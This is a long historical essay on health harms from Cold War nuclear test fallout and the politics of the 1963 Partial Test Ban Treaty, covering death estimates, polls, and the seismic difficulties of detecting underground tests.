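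Thyroid cancer accounts for many more cases than deaths, because fewer than one in ten people who have it die of it. Simon, Bouville and Land estimate in American Scientist that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests will cause about 49,000 cases, on top of some 400,000 that would have occurred without it. Almost all the victims were under 20 at some point between 1951 and 1957. The uncertainty range runs from 11,300 to 212,000 cases, partly because researchers long disagreed about whether iodine-131 is as dangerous as the same dose of radiation from outside the body. Studies of children exposed to fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident suggest that it is nearly or fully as dangerous.

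The AEC's reassurances were most misleading about iodine. Nevada fallout gave the average American a thyroid dose of about 20 milligray, roughly what natural radiation from outside the body delivers in 20 years, and children who drank a lot of milk received more. Averaging the dose over the whole body hid how much the thyroid received. Meyers adds that the AEC tried to suppress a 1963 study by Harold Knapp that identified the danger from iodine-131 in milk.

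Meyers's own estimate of the deaths is far higher. Meyers compared how death rates changed in counties with heavy and light fallout from Nevada, rather than multiplying doses by known risks. This method cancels out lasting differences between counties and national trends. In a March draft, Meyers (2017) put the excess at 330,000 to 441,000 deaths between 1951 and 1973. Another version, which used iodine-131 in milk, gave 395,000 to 695,000, and the 2021 version gives "hundreds of thousands".

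| Estimate | What it counts | Method | US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute and CDC | Cancers from external radiation, all tests | Dose × risk | 22,000 cases, 11,000 deaths |
| American Scientist | Leukaemia, all tests | Dose × risk | 1,800 deaths |
| American Scientist | Thyroid cancer from Nevada iodine-131 | Dose × risk | 49,000 cases |
| IEER | Cancers from external and internal radiation | Additions to the official study | About 17,000 deaths |
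| Meyers, March 2017 | Deaths from any cause, Nevada tests, 1951–73 | Comparison of counties | 330,000 to 441,000 deaths |

Part of the gap arises because the two studies count different things. Meyers includes deaths from every cause, and there is some evidence that radiation contributes to heart disease and strokes. But Meyers finds many times more deaths in little over 20 years, even though the official study counts cancers over people's whole lives. Only about half of those cancers had appeared by 2006.

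The doses make Meyers's estimate hard to believe. UNSCEAR reports an average external dose from Nevada of about 1 millisievert for people in the Midwest and East. If all 160 million Americans had received that dose, the total would be 160,000 person-sieverts, and Meyers's lowest figure would mean about two deaths per person-sievert. Even if internal radiation doubled the dose, there would still be one death per person-sievert, which would mean that a dose of one sievert kills everyone who receives it. Many atomic bomb survivors with doses of that size lived for decades.

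Either slow, low-level exposure is far more deadly per unit of dose than other evidence suggests, or the dose estimates are badly wrong, or something else raised death rates in the counties with more fallout. The last explanation seems most likely. Beyond the areas near the test site, fallout came down mostly where rain happened to fall as the cloud passed. This is close to a natural experiment, but rainy farming counties could also have differed from dry ones in how their populations and health were changing. The fallout map is also an interpolation from at most 100 monitoring stations nationwide.

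*Long-Run Effect of Radiation Exposure on Mortality* (2024) applied a similar comparison to individual death records and also found shorter lives in places with more Nevada fallout. Individual records are better than county totals, but the study still relies on county fallout estimates, so the same hidden differences between counties could bias its result. For now, the official method gives the more credible figure, and roughly 11,000 to 17,000 American cancer deaths is a reasonable estimate if the linear model holds.

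### What happened to exposure after 1963

Fallout declined steeply after the treaty, but most of the early decline had other causes. The data in the table come from UNSCEAR. A microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert, and a petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.

| Year | Atmospheric tests (megatons) | World average dose (microsieverts) | Strontium-90 reaching the ground (petabecquerels) |
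|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 56.8 | 60 | 33 |
| 1959 | 0 | 37 | 46 |
| 1960 | 0.07 | 19 | 16 |
| 1961 | 86.5 | 29 | 19 |
| 1962 | 170.4 | 110 | 63 |
| 1963 | 0 | 113 | 108 |
| 1964 | 0.02 | 69 | 77 |
| 1965 | 0.04 | 45 | 42 |
| 1967 | 3.2 | 25 | 10 |

The dose peaked in 1963, a year when nobody exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. The three powers had carried out their last atmospheric tests in 1962, ending two years of testing that accounted for 257 of the 440 megatons ever exploded above ground. Debris from those tests was still coming down from the stratosphere in 1963. Over the next few years the debris cleared from the stratosphere and the short-lived isotopes decayed, and both would have happened without a treaty as long as the tests did not resume.

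Under the moratorium, with no treaty in force, the average dose fell by more than two thirds between 1958 and 1960. Then the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing, and by 1962 the dose was six times its 1960 level. After 1963 it fell again, reaching 5.5 microsieverts in 1999. The treaty contributed to that long decline only to the extent that it kept the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain from resuming atmospheric tests.

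No agreement could remove the strontium-90 already in the soil. The amount on the ground worldwide levelled off at around 460 petabecquerels between 1967 and 1972 and had decayed to about 250 by 2000, consistent with its half-life of 29 years.

The tests added only about 2 per cent to the world's natural stock of carbon-14, but the new carbon-14 started out in the air, where it roughly doubled the concentration in the northern hemisphere by the mid-1960s. The yearly dose from the added carbon-14 peaked at 7.7 microsieverts in 1964 and fell to about a quarter of that by 2000. Hardly any of it had decayed by then, but most had moved into the oceans and living things, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains no carbon-14, had diluted what remained in the air.

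### How much harm the treaty prevented

Any estimate of how much the treaty prevented depends on what the three powers would have done without it. A low estimate assumes that they would have conducted in the atmosphere only the tests they actually conducted underground, which totaled about 86 megatons, a fifth of the yield of all atmospheric tests. A high estimate assumes that they would have continued at the average 1954–1962 rate of about 44 megatons a year. Each further decade would then have added about as much yield as all the atmospheric tests ever conducted.

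von Hippel gives the collective dose from fission products in all those tests as 4 million person-sieverts. At 5 to 20 per cent per sievert, the low case then means that the treaty prevented some 40,000 to 160,000 cancers worldwide, about half of them fatal. It is probably an underestimate, because the underground tests were mostly smaller and smaller bombs get more of their energy from fission. In the high case, the treaty prevented 200,000 to 800,000 cancers for every decade of testing avoided. Carbon-14 would have added 1.3 to 5.2 million more per decade, spread over thousands of years, but nobody can know how many people will be alive then or how easily doctors will cure cancer. If there is a threshold well above these doses, the treaty prevented almost no harm from global fallout, though it still protected people living near the test sites.

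The high case probably overstates the danger too, because the average includes the enormous Soviet bombs of 1961 and 1962, and missiles needed smaller warheads. Meyers's figure for the treaty is higher still. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) quotes an estimate that the treaty may have saved 11.7 to 24 million American lives, or 6 to 13 per cent of the country's population in 1963. That total is even harder to reconcile with the known doses than the county estimates of past deaths are.

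The treaty came too late for the Americans whom the Nevada tests harmed most. The United States carried out 83 of its 86 atmospheric tests in Nevada before the end of 1958, and the other three, in 1962, were tiny. Most of the people who got thyroid cancer from Nevada's iodine-131 had drunk contaminated milk as children, years before the treaty.

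## Whether public protest or state interests produced the treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty came nine years after Castle Bravo, and in the meantime the three nuclear powers exploded hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere. Those who credit protest with the treaty have to explain this delay, and those who credit state interests have to explain why governments gave up tests that their own generals wanted. Both sides draw on declassified minutes and memoranda, in which officials had less reason to flatter the public than in speeches.

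### The case for protest

The historian Wittner argues in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023) that governments gradually adapted their policies to public demands. Millions of people resisted nuclear weapons in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and many joined new organisations. Americans founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957 and Women Strike for Peace in 1961. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament started in Britain and spread to other Commonwealth countries, and West Germans formed the Struggle Against Atomic Death. In January 1958 Linus Pauling, the chemist who calculated the toll from carbon-14, gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

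Protest also reached electoral politics and diplomacy. In April 1956 Adlai Stevenson, who soon became the Democratic candidate for president, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. India continued the campaign Nehru had begun in 1954 and in 1961 won United Nations support for a comprehensive ban without inspections. Kennedy cared enough about such neutral governments to write to the American ambassador in Delhi that August, asking for a "strong effort" to persuade Nehru of the American position.

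The private record supports Wittner on how much this mattered to Washington. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that the world saw Americans as "skunks", and later told leading weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Secretary of State Dulles warned him that the political losses from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains". In April 1958 Dulles asked a panel of disarmament advisers whether more refined weapons were worth the "moral isolation" of the United States. According to Burr and Montford, Dulles thought the country could lose Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies if it took no steps towards arms control.

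Neither man belonged to the peace movement, so their remarks are good evidence that it had an effect. But both were talking mainly about opinion abroad. They feared losing allies and neutral countries to Soviet propaganda, and a government can fear that without accepting anything the protesters said about fallout.

The movement's most direct contribution came from Norman Cousins, the editor of the Saturday Review and a founder of SANE. Cousins met Kennedy at the White House in November 1962 and then visited the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, twice. Kuznick's *Peace For All Time* credits the second visit with helping to break a deadlock that threatened the negotiations. Cousins then persuaded Kennedy to offer the Soviet Union "a breathtaking new approach" in a speech, and wrote part of it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington in June 1963, and talks opened in Moscow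 the following month. Wittner's article *Looking Back* calls this private citizen's role "critical".

Whether Cousins's mission to Khrushchev counts as protest depends partly on who proposed it. In Wittner's 2023 account, Cousins asked whether Kennedy would like him to go. In History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, Kennedy "implored" Cousins to assure Khrushchev that he was committed to a ban. If Kennedy made the request, he already wanted a treaty and was using a campaigner as a messenger. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings to argue that historians had overlooked Cousins, still describes his part as small.

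### The case for state interests

In March 1958, a month before Dulles spoke of moral isolation, a panel chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe gave Eisenhower a military argument for ending nuclear tests. It reported that by the end of that year the United States "should be ahead of the USSR in nearly all weight classes" of nuclear weapons. It also reported that, with monitoring stations, on-site inspections and overflights in place, the Soviet Union could not significantly improve its weapons through secret tests without a great risk of detection, except at small yields. A halt would therefore preserve the American lead. In November Bethe told Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield".

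The Joint Chiefs of Staff had used the same lead in 1954 as a reason to keep testing, and in April 1963 they still wanted tests "in all environments". So a lead was not enough by itself to make a government stop testing. The Bethe report made a ban defensible on military grounds, but that argument was useful to Eisenhower only once he wanted a ban for other reasons.

Kennedy's main reason for seeking a treaty was concern about the spread of nuclear weapons. Only four countries had tested them by 1961, but in March 1963 he told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. China worried his administration most. Officials considered military action against the Chinese programme but decided that a treaty with Moscow was the best way to press China to stop, or at least to isolate the country. Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union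 might join in action against China. Khrushchev didn't respond to the hints, and argued that the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had the bomb.

Khrushchev had his own reasons to want a treaty. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, independently or through the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships in which the United States would involve its European allies. As early as 1958, State Department analysts suspected that Moscow saw a test ban as "a relatively cheap way" to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They thought a ban could also help the Soviet Union refuse China's requests for weapons. By 1963 the Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly, and Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to portray China as the one country refusing to cooperate on an emotional subject.

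American experts doubted that a ban would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In a 1957 memorandum published in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the CIA judged that a country could build a crude Hiroshima-type bomb without testing, but would have to test a hydrogen bomb. In February 1963 the government's arms control agency did not expect a ban to hinder proliferation significantly, but thought it would improve the chances of other measures against it. Some of Kennedy's advisers had even less confidence in a treaty that left underground tests legal, but thought it "worth a try". Their doubts do not show that this motive was insincere, because governments often act on modest hopes when the danger looks large enough.

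The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a stronger reason to reach an agreement. But talks in New York in January 1963 failed over on-site inspections, and until late spring Khrushchev rejected any treaty that did not cover underground tests. The American University speech and secret messages between the leaders then improved relations enough for new talks. Khrushchev called the speech the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". The negotiators in Moscow finished the text by late July.

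Khrushchev already had an interest in isolating China and restraining West Germany before Kennedy's speech, but the speech could have persuaded him that Kennedy was serious about a deal. On that reading, the speech explains why the talks began that summer but not why Khrushchev wanted a treaty.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The moratorium is the best test of what protest could do without a treaty, because public opinion had to restrain governments that were legally free to test. The Soviet Union moved first, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. The United States had a large series planned in the Pacific for that year. Eisenhower did not cancel it, but he and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, agreed with Khrushchev to hold a conference of scientists on how to detect violations of a ban. On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished their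 report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the end of October if the others did the same.

Eisenhower made the offer against strong resistance from the Defense Department, the AEC and Britain, which all wanted to keep testing. Britain joined only after he agreed to share information on weapon design. Lewis Strauss, who had just left the AEC, visited Eisenhower to object and regarded the decision as a triumph for the Russians. Eisenhower replied that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

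*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral thesis that compares decades of polls with government records, is the most detailed study of how American opinion affected these decisions. Graham reports that two earlier histories credit foreign opinion, more than American, with persuading the State Department to support the halt. Graham argues that ordinary Americans supported a short moratorium only weakly, and that the decision left Eisenhower and later Kennedy open to attack.

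Once the halt had begun, international opinion made it awkward to end. In December 1959 the Defense Department pressed for new tests, but Vice President Richard Nixon concluded that the president could hardly announce them after a goodwill tour and just before a summit. Eisenhower declared the country free to resume testing but did not do so. The following March, officials who opposed the Pentagon and the AEC reminded them that "the international state of mind is one of opposition to nuclear tests". Eisenhower agreed to another year without underground tests as part of a possible treaty. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. This wrecked the summit where the leaders might have settled the terms, but neither side went back to testing.

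By the summer of 1961 Kennedy was preparing to end the moratorium himself. A panel of scientists told him that there was no urgent technical need for tests, but the Joint Chiefs disagreed and the dispute with Moscow over West Berlin was getting worse. In late July he ordered preparations for tests "not earlier than 1962". A few days later he told the National Security Council that the country should clearly resume testing "fairly soon", but that the reaction at the United Nations was a serious problem. Concern about world opinion was delaying tests by months, but might not delay them longer.

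Khrushchev solved Kennedy's problem by resuming tests first. The Soviet Union announced the decision on 31 August and exploded a bomb the next day. The Soviet military had been pressing Khrushchev to break the moratorium, and a Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that the decision was partly a response to the more advanced American weapons programme. The diplomat counted 70 Soviet tests and more than 100 American ones, though the true American figure was closer to 200. American officials thought that Moscow also wanted smaller warheads, anti-missile weapons and a way to frighten the West over Berlin.

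World opinion did not stop the tests that followed. In October the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging the Soviet Union not to explode its 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it on the 30th. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, but when Kennedy learned of a third Soviet explosion he ordered American underground tests to begin. "They had spit in our eye three times," he explained to Stevenson, by then his ambassador to the United Nations. He had wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

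Public opinion still affected how the Americans carried out the tests that Kennedy had reluctantly decided to hold. He waited until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere, and the planners limited the fission yield to reduce fallout. When he heard that one Nevada test might produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph, he asked for it to be held at the end of the series. Glenn Seaborg, the new chairman of the AEC, had advised him to approve atmospheric tests while the Soviet series was still going on, because the reaction might be "much more severe" later.

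### What Americans told pollsters

Polls do not show a simple rise in opposition to testing, as they should if the American public had forced its government into the treaty. The table gives results from Graham's collection, with the questions shortened. The Minnesota and Iowa rows come from state polls, so they do not measure national opinion.

| Date | Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
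| April 1954 | Gallup | Call off the rest of the planned hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | National Opinion Research Center | Continue hydrogen bomb tests, or stop them now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| May 1958 | Minnesota | Carry out this year's Pacific tests, or cancel them? | 62% carry out, 24% cancel, 3% cancel if Russia will keep its word |
| March 1960 | Minnesota | Would starting tests again this year be a good idea or a poor one? | 28% good, 51% poor |
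| September 1961 | Minnesota | Approve of the United States testing again after Russia did? | 89% approve |
| November 1961 | Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no |
| April 1962 | Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 61% yes, 23% no |
| October 1963 | Iowa | Favour or oppose signing the test ban treaty? | 69% favour, 13% oppose |

The Minnesota poll of March 1960 is the only one in Graham's collection in which a majority opposed American atmospheric testing, and it was taken while the Soviet Union was also refraining from tests. National polls found that most Americans again favoured testing by the early summer of 1961, before the Soviet Union resumed. The Soviet tests then pushed support much higher. In a national poll of November 1961, more people opposed than favoured a return to atmospheric testing, but by March 1962, while the heaviest fallout in history was still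 descending, more than 60 per cent favoured it.

The follow-up question in the March 1955 poll explains much of this. The pollsters asked the 80 per cent who wanted to continue testing whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. Of these, 62 per cent said yes, or about half of the whole sample. Adding the 15 per cent who wanted to stop at once gives 65 per cent in favour of a mutual ban. Most Americans objected to stopping alone but were willing to stop if the Russians did.

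Eugene Rosi, a political scientist who studied these polls in the 1960s, noticed the distinction but still concluded that opinion was volatile. Graham separates the two kinds of question and finds opinion fairly steady. Support for continued testing averaged 60 per cent across all the surveys from 1946 to 1963, and support for a mutual ban averaged 67 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s. The distinction helps explain the swings in the table, because Soviet behaviour changed which question people thought they were answering.

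The distinction between a one-sided and a mutual halt also hurt Stevenson's campaign. Eisenhower, who had confidential State Department polls on the subject, attacked Stevenson's proposal to stop testing as one-sided. A national poll in October 1956 described it as an American offer to stop if Russia and Britain did the same. Graham blames Stevenson for failing to make that condition clear, and thinks the issue lost him votes. Only 17 per cent of Minnesotans considered it a major issue in the election, so it can hardly have decided a contest in which Eisenhower won 41 of the 48 states.

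Fallout worried people, but it seldom decided their view of testing. The share who could explain what the word meant rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961, and in April 1957, 52 per cent thought fallout was a real danger. Yet in November 1961, 61 per cent did not think there was then enough of it in the air to be dangerous. Between 1958 and 1963, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the whole public gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. When Minnesotans explained in August 1963 why Russia had agreed to the treaty, 28 per cent mentioned its fear of China and 2 per cent mentioned fallout.

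Graham concludes that support for a mutual agreement helped bring about negotiations, and that concern over fallout played a limited part. The polls support that conclusion about the general public, but they are weaker evidence about protest, because a campaign can influence a government without converting most voters. Graham argues that leaders usually mistake the views of politically active people for those of the public, and that neither Kennedy's pollster nor his security staff knew how much support a mutual ban had. If so, marches, letters and editorials could have shaped policy even though most Americans told pollsters they wanted the tests to continue.

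Graham also thinks that campaigners hurt their own cause by emphasising fallout and a moratorium, and that a better-informed Kennedy might have tried for a comprehensive ban. That is possible, and some of Kennedy's advisers believed he later regretted not trying. But favourable polls in Iowa or Minnesota would not have made Khrushchev accept more inspectors.

### Timing, terms and signatories

The timing of governments' concessions is weak evidence of why they made them. The moratorium followed a rush of tests in 1958, and the treaty followed the record series of 1961 and 1962. Protest tends to grow when testing is heavy, so both dates fit Wittner's account. But a government also loses least by stopping just after it has tested the weapons it had ready, so the dates fit the state-interest account equally well.

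The long delay after Castle Bravo counts against the view that public alarm was enough. In June 1954, at the height of the uproar, Eisenhower reaffirmed his opposition to a test ban. He sought European support for a moratorium in 1957, but serious negotiations did not begin until 1958. SANE and Pauling's petition appeared in those years, which supports Wittner's case. But the Rainier test of September 1957 also showed that weapons development could continue under an atmospheric ban, and Strauss left the AEC in mid-1958. Eisenhower repeatedly mentioned public opinion as a pressure on him during this period, but he felt it for years before he found a way to act on it that his scientists would defend. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978), a history of the debate up to 1960, is one of Graham's main sources for the period.

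Events in the last few months before the treaty point more clearly to state interests. The United States had proposed versions of a ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected them. Khrushchev changed his answer in the early summer of 1963. He faced no contested elections and no independent mass movement at home, although Soviet scientists such as Sakharov had pressed for an end to testing. His quarrel with China, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and his improved opinion of Kennedy explain the change better than any sudden growth in protest.

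The treaty's terms are the strongest evidence that public protest produced it. It banned the tests that spread fallout most widely, and it prohibited underground explosions that sent radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. A wish to stop new nuclear powers does not explain either provision, because a country can develop a bomb by testing underground. Macmillan had warned Eisenhower in 1959 that permitting any tests would leave a loophole for countries to do so. A treaty designed only to keep the bomb from China and West Germany would have needed to ban all underground tests as well.

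But the exception for underground tests also suited the nuclear powers. In July 1962 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told Kennedy that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The campaigners had wanted all testing to end, but the treaty banned only the kind that had frightened the public, on terms that McNamara could defend as an advantage to the United States.

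Most of the countries that signed had little to lose. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already developed hydrogen bombs, and more than a hundred other governments gave up tests that most had no plans to hold. France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused to sign, and both condemned the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France held 50 in the South Pacific. If world opinion could have imposed a ban on governments that badly wanted to test, it should have had more effect on France and China.

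### Protest set the agenda and governments set the terms

The evidence suggests that public protest and state interests together explain the treaty better than either does alone. Protest made testing a diplomatic problem that Eisenhower and Kennedy could not ignore, and it gave atmospheric tests political drawbacks that underground tests did not have. Governments then decided when to make an agreement and what to leave out. In *Political Fallout* (2020), the historian Toshihiro Higuchi makes the related argument that a proposal for arms control also became a measure against radioactive pollution.

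An argument inside the American government in January 1959 shows how public protest and state interests worked together. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, proposed banning atmospheric tests while allowing underground ones, which is nearly what the treaty did four years later. Dulles told him this was politically impossible, because the Russians could break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame. Public opinion was then holding Washington to the goal of a comprehensive ban. By April the negotiations had stalled, and Eisenhower proposed an atmospheric ban himself. Khrushchev rejected it, saying he wanted a comprehensive ban, and the two governments did not agree on a partial one until 1963.

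Protest also influenced state interests, so the two were not wholly separate causes. Eisenhower wanted the support of Japan, Britain and India because it was useful in the contest with the Soviet Union, and Moscow called for a ban partly because this embarrassed Washington. Protest gave both governments a reason to look willing to stop testing, but they still had other interests. In September 1961 Khrushchev decided that new weapons and a show of strength over Berlin mattered more than the approval of people who opposed the tests.

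## Why underground tests stayed legal

The official reason for leaving underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty was verification. Nobody could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without sending inspectors, and the Soviet Union would not admit as many inspectors as the United States wanted. A more cynical explanation is that generals and weapons designers wanted to keep testing, and the difficulty of policing a ban gave them a respectable argument. These explanations are hard to separate because many of the scientists who assessed the detection evidence also had strong views on whether testing should stop.

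### Detecting a test from far away

A nuclear explosion in the air produces sound waves, a pulse of radio waves and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far downwind. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors registered the first explosion almost immediately. Underwater explosions are also easy to detect, because sound travels well through the sea. Tests in space were harder to detect, and in 1959 a joint working group studied how satellites might do so.

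If the rock completely contains an underground test, seismic waves are the only sign of it that reaches other countries. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* divides monitoring these waves into steps: detecting the signals and grouping those from the same source, locating the source, and determining what it was and how large it was.

The signal from Rainier, the contained test of 1957, was difficult even to pick out, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced that instruments had detected the test no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, the AEC raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument recorded many other signals of the same size that day, so nobody could have identified the test from that recording alone. About ten earthquakes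 a day produce waves as large as Rainier's.

Experts in the late 1950s relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and so the first to arrive, to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* notes that seismologists can use the uneven pattern of an earthquake's waves to work out how the fault moved.

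One clear downward movement rules out an explosion. But the first movement from a small event may be too slight to see against the constant trembling of the ground, especially at stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the earth's interior weakens the signal. If only a few stations give a readable signal and all of them show upward movement, an analyst cannot tell whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake, because the other stations might have shown downward movement. Western experts also pointed out that switching a few wires in an instrument would reverse the recorded direction, so they did not want to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

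### How large a tremor a kiloton makes

Seismologists measure the size of a tremor by its magnitude, on a scale where each whole step means waves ten times as large. The historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), gives the rival formulas that American and Soviet scientists put forward in 1959 to convert yield into magnitude. The American one was:

magnitude = 3.65 + log(yield in kilotons)

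The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65. The logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so a 5-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.35. The table compares these results with those from the Soviet formula and from two formulas that seismologists published decades later, after hundreds of underground tests. The magnitude scales do not match exactly, so small differences mean little.

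| Formula (Y is the yield in kilotons) | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1959: 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 4.35 |
| Soviet, 1959: 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.20 | 4.67 |
| Nevada test site, published 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | 4.97 |

Half a unit of magnitude made a large difference to the negotiations, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviet scientists first estimated 7,400 and then 3,000.

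For Nevada, the later formula gives a value about halfway between the two sides' results at 1 kiloton. But the Americans were worried about secret tests in the Soviet Union, and even the Soviet formula underestimated the signals from the main test site there. The rock at that site transmits seismic waves unusually well. Nobody could have known this for certain in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground.

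### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville describes this as effectively a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

The Americans and the Soviets expected different things from the technical talks. Eisenhower had told Khrushchev that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow and the experts only had to arrange the details. The Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviets sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, with their scientists, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

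Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 posts would be needed to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more. William Penney, head of the British team, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. The conference's final report recommended a network of this kind. It concluded that 170 posts could detect atmospheric tests down to 1 kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons.

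The estimates of 650 and 170 monitoring posts differed mostly because the first was for detecting tests as small as 1 kiloton and the second for tests as small as 5. Seismologists could calculate how many posts each threshold required, but seismology couldn't determine how small a secret test had to be for the United States to safely miss it.

Even with the compromise network, inspectors would have to investigate some events on the ground, between 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted an international commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the clean bomb, complained that the conference had ignored deliberate cheating. He wrote that cheaters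 would have a great advantage, as bootleggers do over the police.

### The Hardtack II mistake

The United States tested several more bombs underground in October 1958 as part of a series called Hardtack II. Only two, Blanca and Logan, produced seismic records good enough to check the Geneva findings. On 5 January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that many more earthquakes than expected would be indistinguishable from underground tests. American negotiators told Tsarapkin that the 170 posts would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons instead of 5.

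Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, estimated for Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be impossible to distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

Romney's figures resulted from several errors. He put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at 20,000 a year, when the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought the Geneva network could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but 3 to 3.5 would have been more accurate. He also underestimated the magnitude that a given yield would produce. The new analysis was correct, though, that background noise made the first movement of the ground harder to read than the Geneva experts had assumed.

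The estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes came from AFOAT-1, the secret air force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests. Soviet scientists challenged it, and some of the air force's own scientists had doubts. But according to Burr and Montford, the work was so highly classified that several years passed before a re-evaluation uncovered the mistake. Project Vela, a Defense Department research programme on detecting tests, corrected the estimate in 1962. By then the governments had missed their best chance of a comprehensive ban under Eisenhower.

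When scientists from both sides met in November and December 1959 to discuss the data, they could not agree on the size of Blanca. The Americans averaged all the readings and got a magnitude of 4.8. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out stations at distances where signals are weak and got 5.1. His argument was reasonable, but his colleagues also tried to dismiss all the data because the American seismographs did not exactly match the specifications agreed in 1958. John Tukey, an American statistician, said that other statisticians would look at anyone who followed the Soviet method "in a very peculiar way".

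Barth found that every scientist at the meeting took his own country's side, though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. But the official records contain no instructions to the Americans to emphasise disagreement, and no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The Hardtack mistake was probably honest, and it lasted because the people best placed to correct it could not see the work behind it.

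### The "big hole"

The second American argument against relying on seismographs was that a country could weaken a test's seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which creates strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is lower, so the rock springs back without lasting damage and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves.

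Albert Latter and other scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the air force, developed the theory in 1958 at Teller's suggestion. They calculated that a cavity could make the signal as much as 300 times smaller. Teller and Latter both opposed a test ban and had written a book together. When Latter presented the theory in Geneva, Fedorov asked whether he had come "to help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that".

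There was reason to suspect Latter's motives, but Hans Bethe, one of the most prominent American supporters of a ban, checked his theory, confirmed it and helped to present it. Soviet scientists argued at first that a cavity would not weaken the signal and might even strengthen it. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, reported that they accepted the claims about decoupling in private, but that in public sessions "they denied it". Bethe later said that the Soviet scientists had seemed stunned that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

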